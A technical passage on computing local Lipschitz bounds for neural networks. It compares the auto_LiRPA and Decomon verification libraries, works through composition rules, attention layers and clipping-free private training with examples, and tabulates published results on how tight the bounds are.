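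Decomon offers input regions that auto_LiRPA's documented classes don't. Airbus' *decomon package* lists classes for boxes, norm balls and convex sets given by their vertices, as well as a `GridDomain` class with no description. Decomon's documentation limits the balls to the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms.

All these regions use the same linear bounds and differ only in how the program maximises a linear function over them. CROWN's upper plane in the running example, $2x_1+2x_2+1$, is valid on the whole box, so it is also valid on any smaller region inside it:

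| Region inside the box | How to maximise the plane | Upper bound on $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| The box itself | centre value plus $\ell_1$ norm of $(2,2)$ | $7+4=11$ |
| Euclidean ball of radius 1 around $(2,1)$ | centre value plus $\ell_2$ norm | $7+2.83=9.83$ |
| $\ell_1$ ball of radius 1 around $(2,1)$ | centre value plus $\ell_\infty$ norm | $7+2=9$ |
| Triangle with corners $(1,0)$, $(3,0)$, $(1,2)$ | largest value at a corner | 7 |

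The true maximum on the triangle is 6, at the corner $(3,0)$. Unlike a box, a set of vertices can describe inputs that depend on each other, such as two sensor readings whose sum has a known limit. Ducoffe notes that this option suits only small input dimensions. A box in 20 dimensions has about a million corners, though a program would handle a plain box without listing them.

Her slides also list random perturbations, such as ones drawn uniformly from a box. The certificates for these hold with at least 99.99 per cent confidence and, according to the slides, can be about 1.8 to 3.5 times as strong as worst-case certificates. They can't replace a Lipschitz bound, because that has to hold for every pair of inputs.

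The simplest way to get numbers is a wrapper function:

```python
upper, lower = get_range_box(net,
                             x_min=np.array([[1.0, 0.0]]),
                             x_max=np.array([[3.0, 2.0]]))
```

The function returns the upper bound first, whereas auto_LiRPA returns the lower bound first. Related functions do the same for norm balls, or bound the difference between a wrong label's score and the right label's score. If the upper bound on this difference is negative, no input in the region can receive that wrong label.

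### Does Decomon have a Lipschitz function?

Airbus documents no function in Decomon for computing local Lipschitz bounds. The package reference lists modules for layers, models, metrics and input regions, and its wrapper functions return output ranges or test for misclassification. The functions `relu_prime`, `sigmoid_prime` and `softsign_prime` return the derivative of a single activation at a given value, which Decomon uses to draw tangent lines, but they do not bound a network's Jacobian.

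The tutorials that Ducoffe presented in April 2025 cover bounding a network trained on a sine curve, custom operators, robustness to sensor noise and robustness to misclassification. All four concern outputs or the mechanics of the library. One property on her list for regression models, partial monotonicity, is directly related to derivatives, because if a partial derivative is never negative in the region, the output never falls as that input rises. In the running example, the bound $[1,3]$ on the first partial derivative proves this for $x_1$. Ducoffe names the property in her slides but doesn't give a procedure based on derivative bounds.

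Decomon doesn't appear to compute Lipschitz bounds, though two entries in its release notes might suggest that it does. According to the copy of the notes on Ecosyste.ms, the developers removed a subpackage called `gradient` before version 0.1.0. The notes don't include a description of the subpackage, and nothing indicates that it computed Lipschitz bounds. The same release added a conversion for deel-lip, a library of Keras layers designed to have a limited Lipschitz constant. Decomon converts those layers into ordinary Keras layers and then bounds their outputs. It doesn't compute the Lipschitz guarantee, which comes from how deel-lip constrains the weights during training.

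### What Jacobinet adds

Ducoffe's slides list three requirements for the refactored version of Decomon: Keras 3, a package of extra Keras operations called KerasCustom, and a companion package called Jacobinet. KerasCustom's *keras_custom* describes Jacobinet only as "for Jacobian computation as a Keras layer". So Jacobinet computes a derivative inside Keras, in a form that can be part of a larger model. Computing a derivative this way is different from bounding it over a region.

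Why Decomon needs this package is not stated, but a likely reason is backward propagation. CROWN moves a linear expression back through a `Dense` layer by multiplying the coefficients by the weight matrix, as ordinary backpropagation does with gradients. A package that can build this step for every kind of linear layer, including convolutions, would save Decomon from implementing each one. If this is the reason, the dependency is for computing output bounds and implies nothing about Lipschitz constants.

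If a Jacobian were written as a Keras layer and placed in a Keras model, Decomon could convert the model and use `get_range_box` to bound its outputs, the partial derivatives. Decomon would need a bounding version of every operation in the derivative. For a ReLU network, these include products of two uncertain quantities and step functions, which jump from 0 to 1 where a neuron's input crosses zero. The package reference lists linear bounds for ReLU, sigmoid, hyperbolic tangent, softsign and softplus, but none for a step. Someone could add the step as a custom operator, with the constants 0 and 1 as bounds when the neuron is unstable. Neither project documents this workflow, so the user would have to build it and check its soundness.

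### Building the derivative by hand in Keras

One construction for ReLU networks avoids both the step functions and the products. It is inferred from the operations that Decomon lists, and Airbus does not describe it.

The user first cuts the Keras model off before each activation layer and calls `get_range_box` on each shortened model. This gives pre-activation bounds, which identify the ReLUs whose slope is known. In the running example, the slopes $s$ and $d$ remain free.

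The next step is a new Keras model for the backward graph, whose inputs represent the free slopes. In the last hidden layer the slope multiplies a fixed weight, so $d$ can be an input with the range $[0,1]$, and the hidden-layer entries $a=1+2d$ and $b=1-2d$ are linear in it. The other unstable ReLU requires the product $t=sb$ of two unknowns. As $s$ goes from 0 to 1, this product takes every value between 0 and $b$. An extra input $z$ with the range $[-1,1]$, the known bounds of $b$, can produce the same set of values if the model clips it:

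$$t=\min\bigl(\max(z,\;\min(b,0)),\;\max(b,0)\bigr).$$

Decomon has bounding versions of minimum and maximum, so it can also bound the absolute value, $|J|=\max(J,-J)$. The model can therefore output the whole norm, $|a+t|+|a-2t|$, and the user can pack $d$ and $z$ into one input vector and call `get_range_box`.

Interval propagation gives 9, the same as the earlier calculation with constant bounds. Affine propagation could come closer to 7. How close depends on the lines Decomon uses to bound each minimum and maximum. Clipping uses several such lines, whereas Shi and colleagues use one chord above and one below.

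The construction also grows quickly because every unstable neuron adds an input. A network with 1,000 of them needs a derivative model with 1,000 inputs, and forward affine propagation stores a coefficient for each input at every neuron. This may be acceptable for a small controller, but for an image classifier, copying the weights into PyTorch and using auto_LiRPA is probably less work and less prone to error. Keras stores a `Dense` layer's weight matrix with inputs as rows and PyTorch stores it with outputs as rows, so each matrix has to be transposed. Comparing the two networks' outputs on a few inputs will catch most copying mistakes.

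### Versions and upkeep

auto_LiRPA has an active team, led by Huan Zhang at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and its README names the US National Science Foundation and Toyota Research Institute among its funders. Zhouxing Shi, who led the work on Lipschitz constants, is still one of the developers. The library is the core of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that, by the developers' account, won the annual neural network verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025. This is good evidence that the output bounds get heavy use. It is weaker evidence for the Jacobian code, which that competition's tasks on output properties need not touch.

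The Ecosyste.ms index entry lists March 2025 as the date of the last change to the repository, but this is out of date, since the README on the same page includes news from December 2025. The README gives no release number, and its instructions are to install the library from the repository. Anyone who reports a bound should therefore record the exact commit, which identifies the version of the code they used.

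Decomon's development is slower. Its latest listed release is 0.2.1, a small fix to version 0.2.0, which moved the library from Keras 2 to Keras 3. A copy of the release list from June 2026 dates both releases to more than two years earlier. Ecosyste.ms' *Decomon* shows activity in the repository until about August 2025. The version in Ducoffe's 2025 slides is on a branch called `refactor`, which users install directly from GitHub. She also keeps a copy of the repository, decomon, which is labeled "ongoing development" and has no releases. The released package may therefore have a different interface from the version in the slides.

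The table gives the position on the latest records available in October 2026.

| | auto_LiRPA | Decomon |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch 2.0 or later | Keras 3, with TensorFlow or PyTorch among the backends |
| Input regions | $\ell_p$ balls with $p\ge1$, limited number of changed coordinates, word substitutions, weight changes | Boxes, $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ balls, convex hulls of vertices |
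| Output bounds | Intervals, forward, backward, optimised slopes | Intervals, affine, hybrid, backward |
| Derivative bounds | Jacobian, Jacobian-vector products, $\ell_\infty$ local Lipschitz constants | None documented |
| Activations with output bounds | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, GELU, sine, cosine and others | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, softsign, softplus |
| Activations with derivative bounds | ReLU; tanh and sigmoid since December 2025; others not listed | None documented |
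| Latest release | No release number in the README; install from the repository | 0.2.1, before mid-2024 |
| Maintenance | Active, with new features in December 2025 | Last recorded change about August 2025; refactored version unreleased |
| Licence | BSD 3-Clause | MIT |

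## Where in a network does a local bound hold?

A local Lipschitz bound applies to one region of values and one stretch of the network. In the running example, the bound of 7 covers the whole network and holds for pairs of inputs in the box of radius 1 around $(2,1)$. It does not limit how fast the hidden values change with the input, or how fast the output changes with the hidden values. Those rates need separate bounds over shorter stretches, and a bound for a stretch that starts at a hidden layer also needs a region of that layer's values.

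### Three stretches of the running example

Let $h=(\mathrm{ReLU}(p_1),\mathrm{ReLU}(p_2))$ be the values after the first ReLU layer. As before, $s$ is the slope of the ReLU on $p_2$ and $d$ is the slope of the ReLU on $q_1$.

| Stretch | Region | Jacobian | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to output | the box of inputs | $J_1$ | 7 |
| Input to $h$ | the same box | rows $(1,1)$ and $(s,-2s)$ | 3 |
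| $h$ to output | all values of $h$ that the box can produce | $J_2=(1+2d,\;1-2d)$ | 4 |

Cutting the network after a hidden layer and treating the hidden values as outputs gives a local Lipschitz bound from the input to that layer. The input region stays the same, but the backward graph has one row per hidden neuron, which can require a lot of computation for a wide layer. This is the right bound for a system that compares hidden values directly, such as an image search engine that looks for similar feature vectors.

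The usual calculation already includes most of the steps needed to bound the part of the network from a hidden layer to the output. The method of Shi and colleagues bounds the entries of $J_2$ before it bounds those of $J_1$, and the bounds on $J_2$ hold for every input in the region. In the example, the entries of $J_2$ lie in $[1,3]$ and $[-1,1]$, so its norm is at most $3+1=4$.

### The region for a hidden layer

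The first layers of a network may stretch distances. A box with the same radius as the input box, centred on the hidden values at the input box's centre, can therefore be too small to contain the hidden values for every input in the box.

On the box of radius 0.2 around $(2,0.5)$, the network's true constant is 7. Since $p_2$ is positive throughout the box, $q_1=h_1-h_2-2$ equals $3x_2-2$, which reaches 0.1 at $x_2=0.7$, where the gradient is $(2,5)$. The bound would be too small if we assumed that each hidden value moves by at most 0.2 from its value at the centre, $(2.5,1)$. Then $q_1$ would stay between $-0.9$ and $-0.1$, its ReLU would always be off, and the constant from $h$ to the output would be 2. Multiplying by 3 for the first block would give 6 for the whole network.

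The region must contain the reachable set, which is the set of all hidden values that the inputs can produce. Applying the ReLU to both ends of each pre-activation interval gives a box that contains this set, here $[2.1,2.9]\times[0.4,1.6]$. A ball around $(2.5,1)$ is also valid if its radius is the input radius times the constant of the first block, $0.2\cdot3=0.6$, but it is wider than the box in the first coordinate.

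The reachable set is often much smaller than the box around it. On the original input box of radius 1, the hidden box is $[1,5]\times[0,3]$, with area 12. The reachable set is a quadrilateral of area 6 with corners $(1,1)$, $(3,3)$, $(4.5,0)$ and $(1.5,0)$, plus a line segment from $(4.5,0)$ to $(5,0)$. The segment comes from inputs where $p_2$ is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero.

The unreachable part of the hidden box can make a bound looser. On the input box of radius 0.12 around $(2,0.5)$, $q_1$ never exceeds $-0.14$, so the constant from $h$ to the output is 2. If the last layers are analysed separately over the hidden box $[2.26,2.74]\times[0.64,1.36]$, $q_1$ can reach 0.1 and the constant rises to 4. Keeping the first layers attached avoids this, because CROWN then bounds $q_1$ directly from the input.

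The largest Jacobian norm is guaranteed to bound the Lipschitz constant only on a convex region, and the quadrilateral with its segment isn't convex. For example, suppose a first block sends $x\in[-1,1]$ to $(h_1,h_2)=(x/10,\,|x|)$, which traces a narrow V. The rest of the network could return 0 on the lower half of the V, $h_2-\tfrac12$ on the upper right arm and $\tfrac12-h_2$ on the upper left arm, with a steep change only in the gap between the arms. Its Jacobian norm is then at most 1 at every reachable value. But the tips $(0.1,1)$ and $(-0.1,1)$ are 0.2 apart and their outputs differ by 1, so the Lipschitz constant is at least 5.

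Bounding the Jacobian at reachable values is enough for a Lipschitz bound over the network's inputs, because the straight line between two points in the input box stays inside the box. For a Lipschitz bound over pairs of hidden values, the Jacobian bound has to cover a convex region that contains the reachable set, such as the whole hidden box.

### The composition rule and its price

Suppose a block $h$ maps inputs in $X$ to hidden values, a second block $g$ maps hidden values to outputs, and $Z$ is any region that contains all of $h(X)$. Then

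$$L(g\circ h,\,X)\;\le\;L(g,\,Z)\cdot L(h,\,X).$$

To prove it, take any two inputs $x$ and $y$ in $X$. Their hidden values both lie in $Z$, so the constant of $g$ on $Z$ applies to them, and the constant of $h$ on $X$ then applies to the inputs:

$$\|g(h(x))-g(h(y))\|\;\le\;L(g,Z)\,\|h(x)-h(y)\|\;\le\;L(g,Z)\,L(h,X)\,\|x-y\|.$$

The first inequality fails if $Z$ leaves out a reachable value, which is why the figure of 6 was wrong. Both factors must also use the same norm for the hidden values. The rule can be applied repeatedly for more than two blocks if each block's region contains everything the previous block can produce from its own region.

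*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in Lipschitz limits, gives the rule for a chain of layers over their whole input spaces, which is to multiply the layers' Lipschitz bounds. Computing each layer's bound over only its reachable region can make that factor smaller, but the factors must still be multiplied.

In the running example, the first block has constant 3 and the rest of the network has constant 4, so the product is 12, while the true constant is 7. As with the layer product, the bound is too large because the two blocks stretch different steps the most. The steepest input step is $(1,1)$. The first block maps it to $(2,-1)$, a growth factor of 2, and the rest of the network maps that to $7$, a factor of 3.5.

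The bound depends on where we cut the network. The constant from the input to the values after the second ReLU layer is 3, and the output weights $(2,1)$ have norm 3, so cutting there gives a bound of $3 \cdot 3 = 9$. Cutting at every layer gives the layer product, 18.

A skip connection adds a block's input to its output, so its bound is a sum instead of a product. The constant of $x+g(x)$ is at most $1+L(g,X)$. If $g(x)=-x/2$, this bound is 1.5, but $x+g(x)=x/2$ has a constant of 0.5.

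Splitting a network is still useful if one part is too large for linear relaxation or contains an unsupported operation. One can bound that part with a cruder method and use linear relaxation for the rest, as long as the region for each part contains all the values that reach it.

### Neurons that are constant on the region

The layer product doesn't depend on the region, but a small change makes it local. If a ReLU is off everywhere in the region, its output there is always zero, so we can delete its row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the weight matrix after it.

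Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, used this idea to train networks. Let $I_k$ be a diagonal matrix with entry 0 for each neuron in layer $k$ that is always off and 1 for every other neuron. For a network with three weight matrices, their bound is

$$L\;\le\;\|W_3I_2\|\cdot\|I_2W_2I_1\|\cdot\|I_1W_1\|,$$

where the norm is the spectral norm, the most that a matrix can stretch a vector in Euclidean length. Huang and colleagues use interval propagation to look for neurons that are off. It never marks a varying neuron as off, but its bounds are loose, so it can miss some that are. The bound is never worse than the ordinary layer product. Deleting a column only restricts the steps that can enter the matrix, and deleting a row only drops an entry from the result.

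In the running example, on the box of radius 0.25 around $(2,0.3)$, the neuron $q_1$ is always off. Linear bounds prove this by giving $q_1\le-0.35$, while interval propagation gives only $q_1\le0.15$. Deleting the neuron leaves $(1,1)$ of $W_2$ and the single weight 1 of $W_3$. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm the product drops from 18 to $3\cdot2\cdot1=6$, while the exact constant is 3. In the Euclidean norm it drops from 7.28 to 3.26, and the exact constant is 2.24. The remaining error comes from multiplying the norms of the matrices instead of taking the norm of their product. On this box $p_2$ is always positive, so the first ReLU layer does nothing, and the norm of $(1,1)W_1=(2,-1)$ gives the exact value. The method of Huang and colleagues deletes neurons that are always off but doesn't merge layers whose neurons are always on. On the larger box no neuron is always off, so the bound is the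 layer product again.

Clipping each ReLU at a learned upper threshold $\theta$ makes more neurons constant. A neuron with pre-activation bounds $[7,9]$ and threshold 6 always returns 6, so it can be removed too. A penalty added to the training loss also pushes neurons towards one of the two flat parts of the clipped ReLU.

The tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and allowed changes of Euclidean length up to $36/255$. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and whose label provably cannot change within that distance. For a network with eight layers, the best earlier method reached 51.3 per cent, and training with the local bound reached 54.3 per cent. Applying the local bound to the earlier network after training raised its figure only to 51.8 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came from networks adapting to the bound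 during training, so a user analysing an existing network can expect a smaller improvement.

The network trained with the local bound had more varying neurons than the earlier one, but its Lipschitz bound was tighter. Huang and colleagues conclude that training removed the rows and columns that contributed most to the norms.

A local bound has to be recomputed for every image. Huang and colleagues skip the 51.0 per cent of images that the global bound already certifies and the 35.2 per cent that the network already gets wrong, with or without an attack, which leaves 13.8 per cent. They find the spectral norms by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose, and which needed 137 rounds on average for one layer of this network. Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping too early gives a number too small to be a bound. Training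 with two rounds gave a certified accuracy of 0.5 per cent when power iteration started from a random vector, and the full 54.3 per cent when it started from the vector saved in the previous pass through the data.

### Layers with no global constant

Some functions, such as $t^2$, have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs because their slope grows without limit. The slope of $t^2$ is $2t$, so its constant on an interval $[l,u]$ is $2\max(|l|,|u|)$. If the running example squared $p_2$ instead of applying a ReLU, the constant of that step would be 6 on the original box, where $p_2$ lies in $[-3,3]$. Pre-activation bounds give the range of the slope, here $[-6,6]$, and the chords for a general slope interval then apply.

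According to Brau and colleagues, all standard layers except attention have a finite global Lipschitz constant. A transformer uses attention to combine the vectors at different positions in a text or image. In the usual dot-product form, attention averages values computed from the input vectors, using weights that depend on products of input vectors.

A case with two positions, each holding a single number, shows the problem. With all weight matrices set to 1, the output at the first position is

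$$o=w\,x_1+(1-w)\,x_2,\qquad w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x_1(x_1-x_2)}} .$$

At $x_1=0$ both positions have weight one half, and the derivative of $o$ with respect to $x_1$ is $\tfrac12+\tfrac14x_2^2$. This is 25.5 at $x_2=10$ and about 2,500 at $x_2=100$. A small change in $x_1$ shifts the weights, which changes $o$ more when the two values are farther apart.

If both inputs stay between $-R$ and $R$, the slope is limited. The derivative of $w$ contains the factor $w(1-w)$, which is at most $\tfrac14$, and $|x_1-x_2|$ is at most $2R$. Adding up the two partial derivatives gives an $\ell_\infty$ Lipschitz bound of

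$$1+\frac{2R}{4}\,(3R+R)=1+2R^2,$$

which is 3 for $R=1$ and 201 for $R=10$. Attention therefore has a local constant on every bounded region, but the constant can grow with the square of the region's size.

If inputs are unbounded, there may be no single Lipschitz constant that holds for every region, even if each region is small. For squaring, the constant on an interval of radius $\varepsilon$ around $c$ is $2(|c|+\varepsilon)$, which is finite for every $c$ but grows without limit as $|c|$ grows. This problem does not arise if the inputs have natural limits, as pixel values do, or if the user clips them before they enter the network.

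A normalisation layer can also limit the region for the layers after it. It subtracts the mean of a group of values and divides by their standard deviation, so $n$ normalised values have Euclidean length at most $\sqrt n$, however large the original values were. Attention after such a layer therefore has a finite Lipschitz constant for any network input. But the normalisation is steep where the original values are almost equal. Programs usually add a small number $\kappa$ to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, and the slope can then be as high as $1/\sqrt\kappa$, or about 316 for $\kappa=10^{-5}$. A local bound is much lower if the standard deviation stays well above zero throughout the region.

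Some functions have no Lipschitz constant even on a bounded region. The square root has infinite slope at zero, so it has no Lipschitz constant on $[0,1]$, though its constant on $[0.01,1]$ is 5. For such functions, the pre-activation bounds must exclude the singular point to give a finite Lipschitz bound, and loose bounds may include it.

### Private training without gradient clipping

Differential privacy limits how much a single training example can affect the result of training, so that nobody can infer much about that example from the finished network. The standard method, DP-SGD, computes the gradient of the loss for each example, shortens any gradient longer than a chosen limit, averages the gradients and adds random noise in proportion to the limit. The shortening, called gradient clipping, biases the average and takes time and memory because the program has to handle a separate gradient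 for each example.

*DP-SGD Without Clipping* (Béthune, Masséna and colleagues, 2023) removes the clipping step by proving in advance how large a gradient's norm can be. This requires a bound on derivatives with respect to the weights, rather than the inputs as in an ordinary local Lipschitz bound, because training changes the weights. The bound must also hold for every admissible example, including those not in the dataset, and not just in a small region. If the noise level were computed from a small box around each private example, it could itself reveal something about the data.

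For a dense layer $y=Wx$, changing the weights by $E$ changes the output by $Ex$, whose length is at most $\|E\|\,\|x\|$. The constant with respect to the weights is therefore the length of the layer's input. Béthune and colleagues start with a limit $X_0$ on the length of any admissible example and compute a limit $X_k$ on the output length of each layer $k$. They then work backwards from the loss. For a batch of $b$ examples, the contribution of one example to the average gradient of layer $k$ is at most

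$$\Delta_k=\frac{L}{b}\cdot\Bigl(\prod_{i>k}\ell_i\Bigr)\cdot K_k\,X_{k-1}.$$

Here $L$, the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the network's output, is $\sqrt2$ for the usual classification loss, and $\ell_i$ is the Lipschitz constant of layer $i$. The factor $K_k$ is 1 for a dense layer and at most 3 for a convolution with a $3\times3$ window. The noise in each layer is proportional to $\Delta_k$.

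The formula multiplies one constant per layer, so it is useful only if those constants are close to 1. With a constant of 1.1 in each of 50 layers, the product is about 117. After each training step, Béthune and colleagues project the weight matrices back to a spectral norm of at most 1. They prefer layers that preserve gradient length, because the true gradients then stay closer to the bound. They exclude ordinary batch normalisation because it has no suitable constant and stores averages of the private data.

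Both this formula and the composition rule require bounded inputs. A first layer can provide the bound by clipping any example whose norm exceeds $X_0$. A clipping layer also allows an ordinary pretrained network to serve as a fixed feature extractor. Béthune and colleagues placed one between MobileNetV2, an image network with no Lipschitz constraint, and a small constrained classifier. The layer bounds the region of inputs that the classifier can receive, so MobileNetV2 doesn't need to be analysed. Private training changes only the classifier, and the quality of the fixed features limits its accuracy.

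On nine tabular datasets, the method's best results were mostly close to those of DP-SGD at the same privacy level. Its AUROC (a ranking score where 100 is perfect) was clearly worse on one dataset, at 82.2 against 90.0, and better on another, at 75.1 against 66.8. It was faster on all nine, taking 80 seconds on the census data compared with 820 for DP-SGD.

Barczewski and Ramon (2023), in *DP-SGD with weight clipping*, take the constants $\ell_i$ from the current weights instead of the largest weights allowed. This gives a smaller bound without weakening privacy, because the current weights already contain the noise from earlier steps. But in their derivation, $X_k$ is the largest input length in the current batch. Removing one example can change that maximum, so a privacy proof must account for the change or use a limit that doesn't depend on the batch.

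They also change the normalisation layer to divide by the standard deviation only if it exceeds 1, and state that the layer's Lipschitz constant is then at most 1 in the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms. This holds for the Euclidean norm, which their noise calculation uses, but not for $\ell_\infty$. Subtracting the mean turns the step $(1,-1,-1,-1)$ into $(1.5,-0.5,-0.5,-0.5)$, which raises its $\ell_\infty$ norm from 1 to 1.5.

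### Which parts auto_LiRPA and Decomon could serve

Béthune and colleagues mention both libraries in a single remark. They write that auto_LiRPA and Decomon give tighter bounds for $X_k$, the largest output length of a layer, but that their own method takes much less computation. They add that the projection keeps their bounds tighter in practice than in the worst case, and they leave combining the approaches to future work. The remark concerns output bounds, which both libraries provide, so it is not evidence that either library computes the Lipschitz constants in the formula.

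To illustrate the possible gain, suppose the original box in the running example contains all admissible inputs, so that $X_0=\sqrt{13}\approx3.61$. The derivative of the output with respect to $W_3$ is the vector $(\mathrm{ReLU}(q_1),\mathrm{ReLU}(q_2))$, and the table compares bounds on its length.

| Calculation | Limit on the length |
|---|---|
| Multiplying spectral norms and adding the bias | 13.74 |
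| Interval bounds, $q_1\le3$ and $q_2\le8$ | 8.54 |
| Linear bounds, $q_1\le3$ and $q_2\le6$ | 6.71 |
| True maximum on the box | 6 |

The results differ partly because the calculations cover different regions. The first covers every input of length up to 3.61, for which the true maximum is 8.06, while the other two cover the box. Either library could supply the intervals.

The bounds have the most room for improvement in the network's inner layers. Béthune and colleagues compared their bounds with actual gradients for their best CIFAR-10 network. The gradients reached 30 to 50 per cent of the bound in the last layer, but less than 10 per cent in the inner blocks. They name $X_{k-1}$, which linear relaxation could reduce, as one likely cause. The other cause is that the bound assumes the worst alignment between a layer's input and the gradient backpropagated from the loss. Reducing $X_{k-1}$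 would not change that assumption.

The product of the $\ell_i$ is a Lipschitz constant for the part of the network from a hidden layer to the output, so auto_LiRPA's Jacobian bounds could in principle replace it. The gain is probably small for these networks, because training already keeps each factor at or below 1 and the layers are designed to come close to 1. The formula also needs the spectral norm of the Jacobian from the hidden layer to all the class scores, whereas auto_LiRPA bounds the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which can be smaller. For example, a column with two entries of 1 has $\ell_\infty$ norm 1 but spectral norm $\sqrt2$. With $m$ scores, multiplying the $\ell_\infty$ bound by $\sqrt m$ gives a valid bound on the spectral norm, but for ten classes this factor is about 3.2, which would probably cancel any gain.

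A local bound also loses much of its tightness in private training, because the region has to be the set of all admissible inputs, such as every image with pixel values between 0 and 1, and many neurons are unstable on a region that large. The weights change at every step, so a program would have to recompute the bound once per step, though not once per example.

Decomon seems well suited to the software from Béthune and colleagues because it can convert layers from deel-lip, the library they built on. But they ran their software on TensorFlow 2.8, which predates Keras 3, so a user would have to update the training code or use an older Decomon release.

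## How tight are the bounds, and what do they cost?

On the running example, linear relaxation gave the exact constant of 7. With output weights $(2,3)$, it gave 10.5, where the true constant is 10. Trained networks have far more unstable neurons, and the main evidence about them comes from Shi and colleagues' experiments comparing their method with earlier ones. They tested small networks, some with known exact constants, and then image classifiers for which they had no exact values.

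### Small networks

The small networks sort artificial data with 16 inputs into ten classes. Those in the first table have two hidden layers of equal width, and the region is a box around one data point. Shi and colleagues don't state the box's radius for this comparison, but it was evidently 0.1, because a separate experiment on the effect of the radius gives exactly the same width-64 results at that value.

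| Method | Width 32 | Width 64 | Width 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer product | 24.31 | 33.02 | 49.39 |
| LipSDP, converted to $\ell_\infty$ | 21.49 (11 s) | 27.27 (103 s) | no result |
| LipMIP | 12.13, exact (16 s) | 102.64 at time limit | 456.89 at time limit |
| LipBaB | 12.13, exact (3 s) | 30.59 (63 s) | 73.71 (61 s) |
| RecurJac | 12.38 (17 s) | 20.25 (17 s) | 47.23 (17 s) |
| Linear relaxation | 12.28 (7 s) | 17.45 (6 s) | 35.66 (7 s) |
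| Linear relaxation with branch and bound | 12.13 (8 s) | 16.30 (14 s) | 28.69 (60 s) |

LipMIP is Jordan and Dimakis's integer-programming solver, and LipBaB is an exact search based on interval bounds. LipSDP bounds the Euclidean Lipschitz constant over the whole input space. The time limit was 1,000 seconds each for LipMIP and LipSDP, and 60 seconds for branch and bound.

At width 32, the linear relaxation bound was 1.2 per cent above the exact value. At the larger widths the exact value is unknown, but it can't exceed the lowest upper bound in the column. The single-pass bound was therefore at least 7 per cent too high at width 64 and at least 24 per cent too high at width 128.

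An exact solver that runs out of time can return a very poor bound. At width 128, for example, LipMIP's bound is nine times the layer product. But on the smallest network, LipBaB found the exact constant faster than linear relaxation found an approximate one.

The running times in this table are only a rough guide because they come from a single data point. RecurJac took about 17 seconds at every width but averaged 0.22 seconds per image on a handwritten-digit network with 784 inputs, so most of the 17 seconds was probably one-off start-up time.

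The same comparison on small convolutional networks gave similar results. With 4, 8 and 16 filters per layer, linear relaxation returned bounds of 4.69, 8.41 and 30.28, while RecurJac returned 5.02, 9.02 and 38.19.

### Greater depth and larger boxes

The next table gives results for different numbers of layers at width 32, then for different box radii with the three-layer network of width 64. "Depth" includes the output layer.

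| Network and region | Exact | RecurJac | Linear relaxation | With branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 2 | 15.42 | 15.45 | 16.00 | 15.42 |
| Depth 3 | 12.13 | 12.38 | 12.28 | 12.13 |
| Depth 4 | 12.32 | 13.95 | 13.24 | 12.36 |
| Depth 8 | unknown | 195.16 | 35.64 | 30.32 |
| Radius 0.01 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 |
| Radius 0.05 | 15.71 | 16.17 | 16.00 | 15.82 |
| Radius 0.1 | unknown | 20.25 | 17.45 | 16.30 |
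| Radius 0.2 | unknown | 65.28 | 40.34 | 32.70 |

At depth 2, RecurJac's bound was closer to the exact constant than linear relaxation's, probably because of the different pre-activation bounds mentioned earlier. With more layers, linear relaxation gave the tighter bound, and at depth 8 RecurJac's was more than five times as large.

The radius matters even more. At a radius of 0.01, every method in the table was exact, presumably because few neurons could switch. The linear-relaxation bound more than doubled when the radius increased from 0.1 to 0.2.

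LipSDP's global bound for this network, 27.27 after conversion, is lower than both linear-relaxation bounds at radius 0.2. If the LipSDP bound is valid, the true local constant is at most 27.27, so the single-pass bound was at least 48 per cent too high and the branch-and-bound result was at least 20 per cent too high.

The 40.34 at radius 0.2 is also higher than the layer product of 33.02 that Shi and colleagues report. This would be impossible if both figures used $\ell_\infty$ norms for the same outputs. Multiplying a Jacobian entry by a slope between 0 and 1 never increases its absolute value, so interval bounds on the backward graph can't exceed the product of the layers' largest absolute row sums, and the chords are at least as tight as intervals.

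The paper describes the layer product only as multiplying "the induced norm of each layer". It may use Euclidean norms and a conversion factor, which can give a smaller product. An $\ell_\infty$ layer product for this network would have to be at least 40.34, so the published comparisons with the layer product may understate the improvement over an $\ell_\infty$ product. Computing the layer product takes almost no time, so a user can compute it alongside the relaxation bound and keep the smaller of the two.

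### Image classifiers

Shi and colleagues averaged the bounds over the first 100 test images in each image dataset: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet (both colour photographs). They don't give the radius of the boxes for these experiments either, so the values can't be compared with results from other papers.

| Network | Layer product | RecurJac | Linear relaxation | Time per image |
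|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 s |
| MNIST, 2 convolutional layers | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2 convolutional layers | 1,707,253 | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 s |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers | 365,293,440 | 12,502,332 | 1,049,448 | 30 s |
| TinyImageNet, 2 convolutional layers | 1,512,185 | 24,032 | 4,557 | 95 s |
| TinyImageNet, 4 convolutional layers | 87,148,664 | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s |

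Each convolutional network also has a fully connected hidden layer and an output layer. The first network has only two hidden layers of 20 neurons. Based on the layer sizes in the paper's appendix, the convolutional network for MNIST has about 9,000 hidden neurons, and the larger one for CIFAR-10 has about 94,000.

The MNIST results don't depend on a single training run. Shi and colleagues trained each network from five random starting points. For the fully connected network, their bound averaged 734 (standard deviation 64), compared with 1,154 (standard deviation 98) for RecurJac. For the convolutional network, the averages were 4,896 and 11,174.

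RecurJac's original program can't handle the CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet networks, so Shi and colleagues put its horizontal lines into their own program. This makes these rows the best test of the chords themselves. The chords lowered the bound by a factor of 4 to 5 on the smaller networks and by factors of 12 and 28 on the larger ones.

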